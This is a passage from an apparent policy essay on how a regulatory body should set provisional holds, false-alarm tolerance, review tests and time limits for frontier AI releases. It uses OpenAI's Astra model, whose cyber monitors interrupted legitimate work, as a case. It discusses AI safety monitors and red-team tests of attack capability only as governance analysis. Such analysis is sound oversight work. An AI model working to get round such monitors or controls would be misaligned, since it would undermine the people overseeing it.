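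AISI published its results almost four months after OpenAI's first statement and almost three months after the model's release. If OpenAI had waited for those results before adding any protection, it would have developed and sold Astra without the new safeguards until then. OpenAI was right to take precautions in August, and would have been right even if the later tests had not confirmed the gain.

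### The cost of false alarms

Precautions have drawbacks even when the gain is real. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also limited the model's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers at first. Other defenders, who could have used those functions to find and repair flaws in their own systems, had to work with weaker tools. If the model had turned out to be less capable than expected, the restrictions would have hindered them for no benefit.

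A body that follows the decision rule will raise many false alarms. If it blocks releases when the chance of a dangerous gain is just over 40%, almost six in ten of those blocks will be needless, even if its estimates are perfect. If it requests documents when the chance is 2%, 49 in 50 requests will be needless. The body should explain this in advance so that people don't take each false alarm as a sign of incompetence. It should also record how often its actions prove necessary. If only one block in 50 proves necessary, its estimates are much too high.

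Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and erring on the side of caution when data are limited. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds in place before a disaster. This is sensible when the possible harm is severe, but a margin of safety produces more false alarms. Someone has to check afterwards which alarms were false and lift the measures they triggered.

Precautions taken before a gain is confirmed can easily go unreviewed. The people who would benefit from lifting a restriction may have no access to the model and so no way to show that it is safe, while officials take little risk by leaving the restriction in place. Meanwhile, other companies may release equally capable models, so that the restriction no longer prevents much harm but still limits users as much as before. A precaution can also become too weak if the model gets better tools and nobody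 strengthens the safeguards. The body would find both problems if it reviewed its precautions regularly.

### What makes a provisional measure defensible

A time limit reduces the harm done if the body is wrong, so the body needs less evidence to act. Suppose a mistaken two-week hold on a release does 4 units of harm, compared with 40 for a mistaken open-ended block. If the gain is real, the hold does 46 units of good, because it keeps the model off the market until the test results arrive. The body should then impose the hold if the chance that the gain is real exceeds 8%. The engineer's report, which was far too weak to justify a block, would be just enough. But this works only if the hold ends. If officials renew it automatically every two weeks, the harm will reach 40 units after 20 weeks, and they will have blocked the model on evidence that didn't justify a block.

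The body should also name, at the start, the test that would end the measure. The company then knows what it has to show, and officials can't keep asking for more studies. The model must be able to either pass or fail the test, which rules out saturated benchmarks. The test also needs a stated budget. For a model in Astra's position in August, the body might have chosen ten current, fully updated systems and given an independent team three weeks and a fixed number of tokens. If the team produced no working attacks, the hold would end. If it produced three or more, the body would move to longer-lasting safeguards. If it produced one or two, the body could extend the hold once while the team investigated.

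The body also has to decide what happens if the test is late or inconclusive. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. If a provisional hold followed this rule strictly, it might never end, because a developer may never be able to prove that a model is harmless. The hold should usually lapse unless the body makes a new finding, as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would. However, its time limit should pause if the developer withholds the model or its records, so that the developer doesn't benefit from causing the delay.

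Open-weight models need the opposite default, because nobody can undo their release. If the test of an unreleased open-weight model is inconclusive, the hold on release should continue until there is a usable result. The next test should have a firm date so that the hold doesn't become permanent by neglect.

If the body publishes its reasons for acting, others can check whether it is following its own rules. It should state the suspected gain, the evidence for it, a rough estimate of the chance that the gain is real, and the burdens it expects to impose. Some details, such as unrepaired flaws, will have to stay secret, but an independent reviewer can check them. An estimate such as "between 5% and 15%" is more useful than "credible concerns", even if it looks vague, because critics can dispute it and the body can later compare it with what happened.

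OpenAI's August statement met some of these conditions. It defined the capability, described the precautions and gave the general reason for them. It didn't set a review date or say which results would have led the company to relax the new controls. OpenAI also held back a large training run after the Hugging Face breach. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but described those requirements only in general terms. Outsiders can't tell how demanding they were, or whether OpenAI would have kept the run on hold if meeting them had taken another six months.
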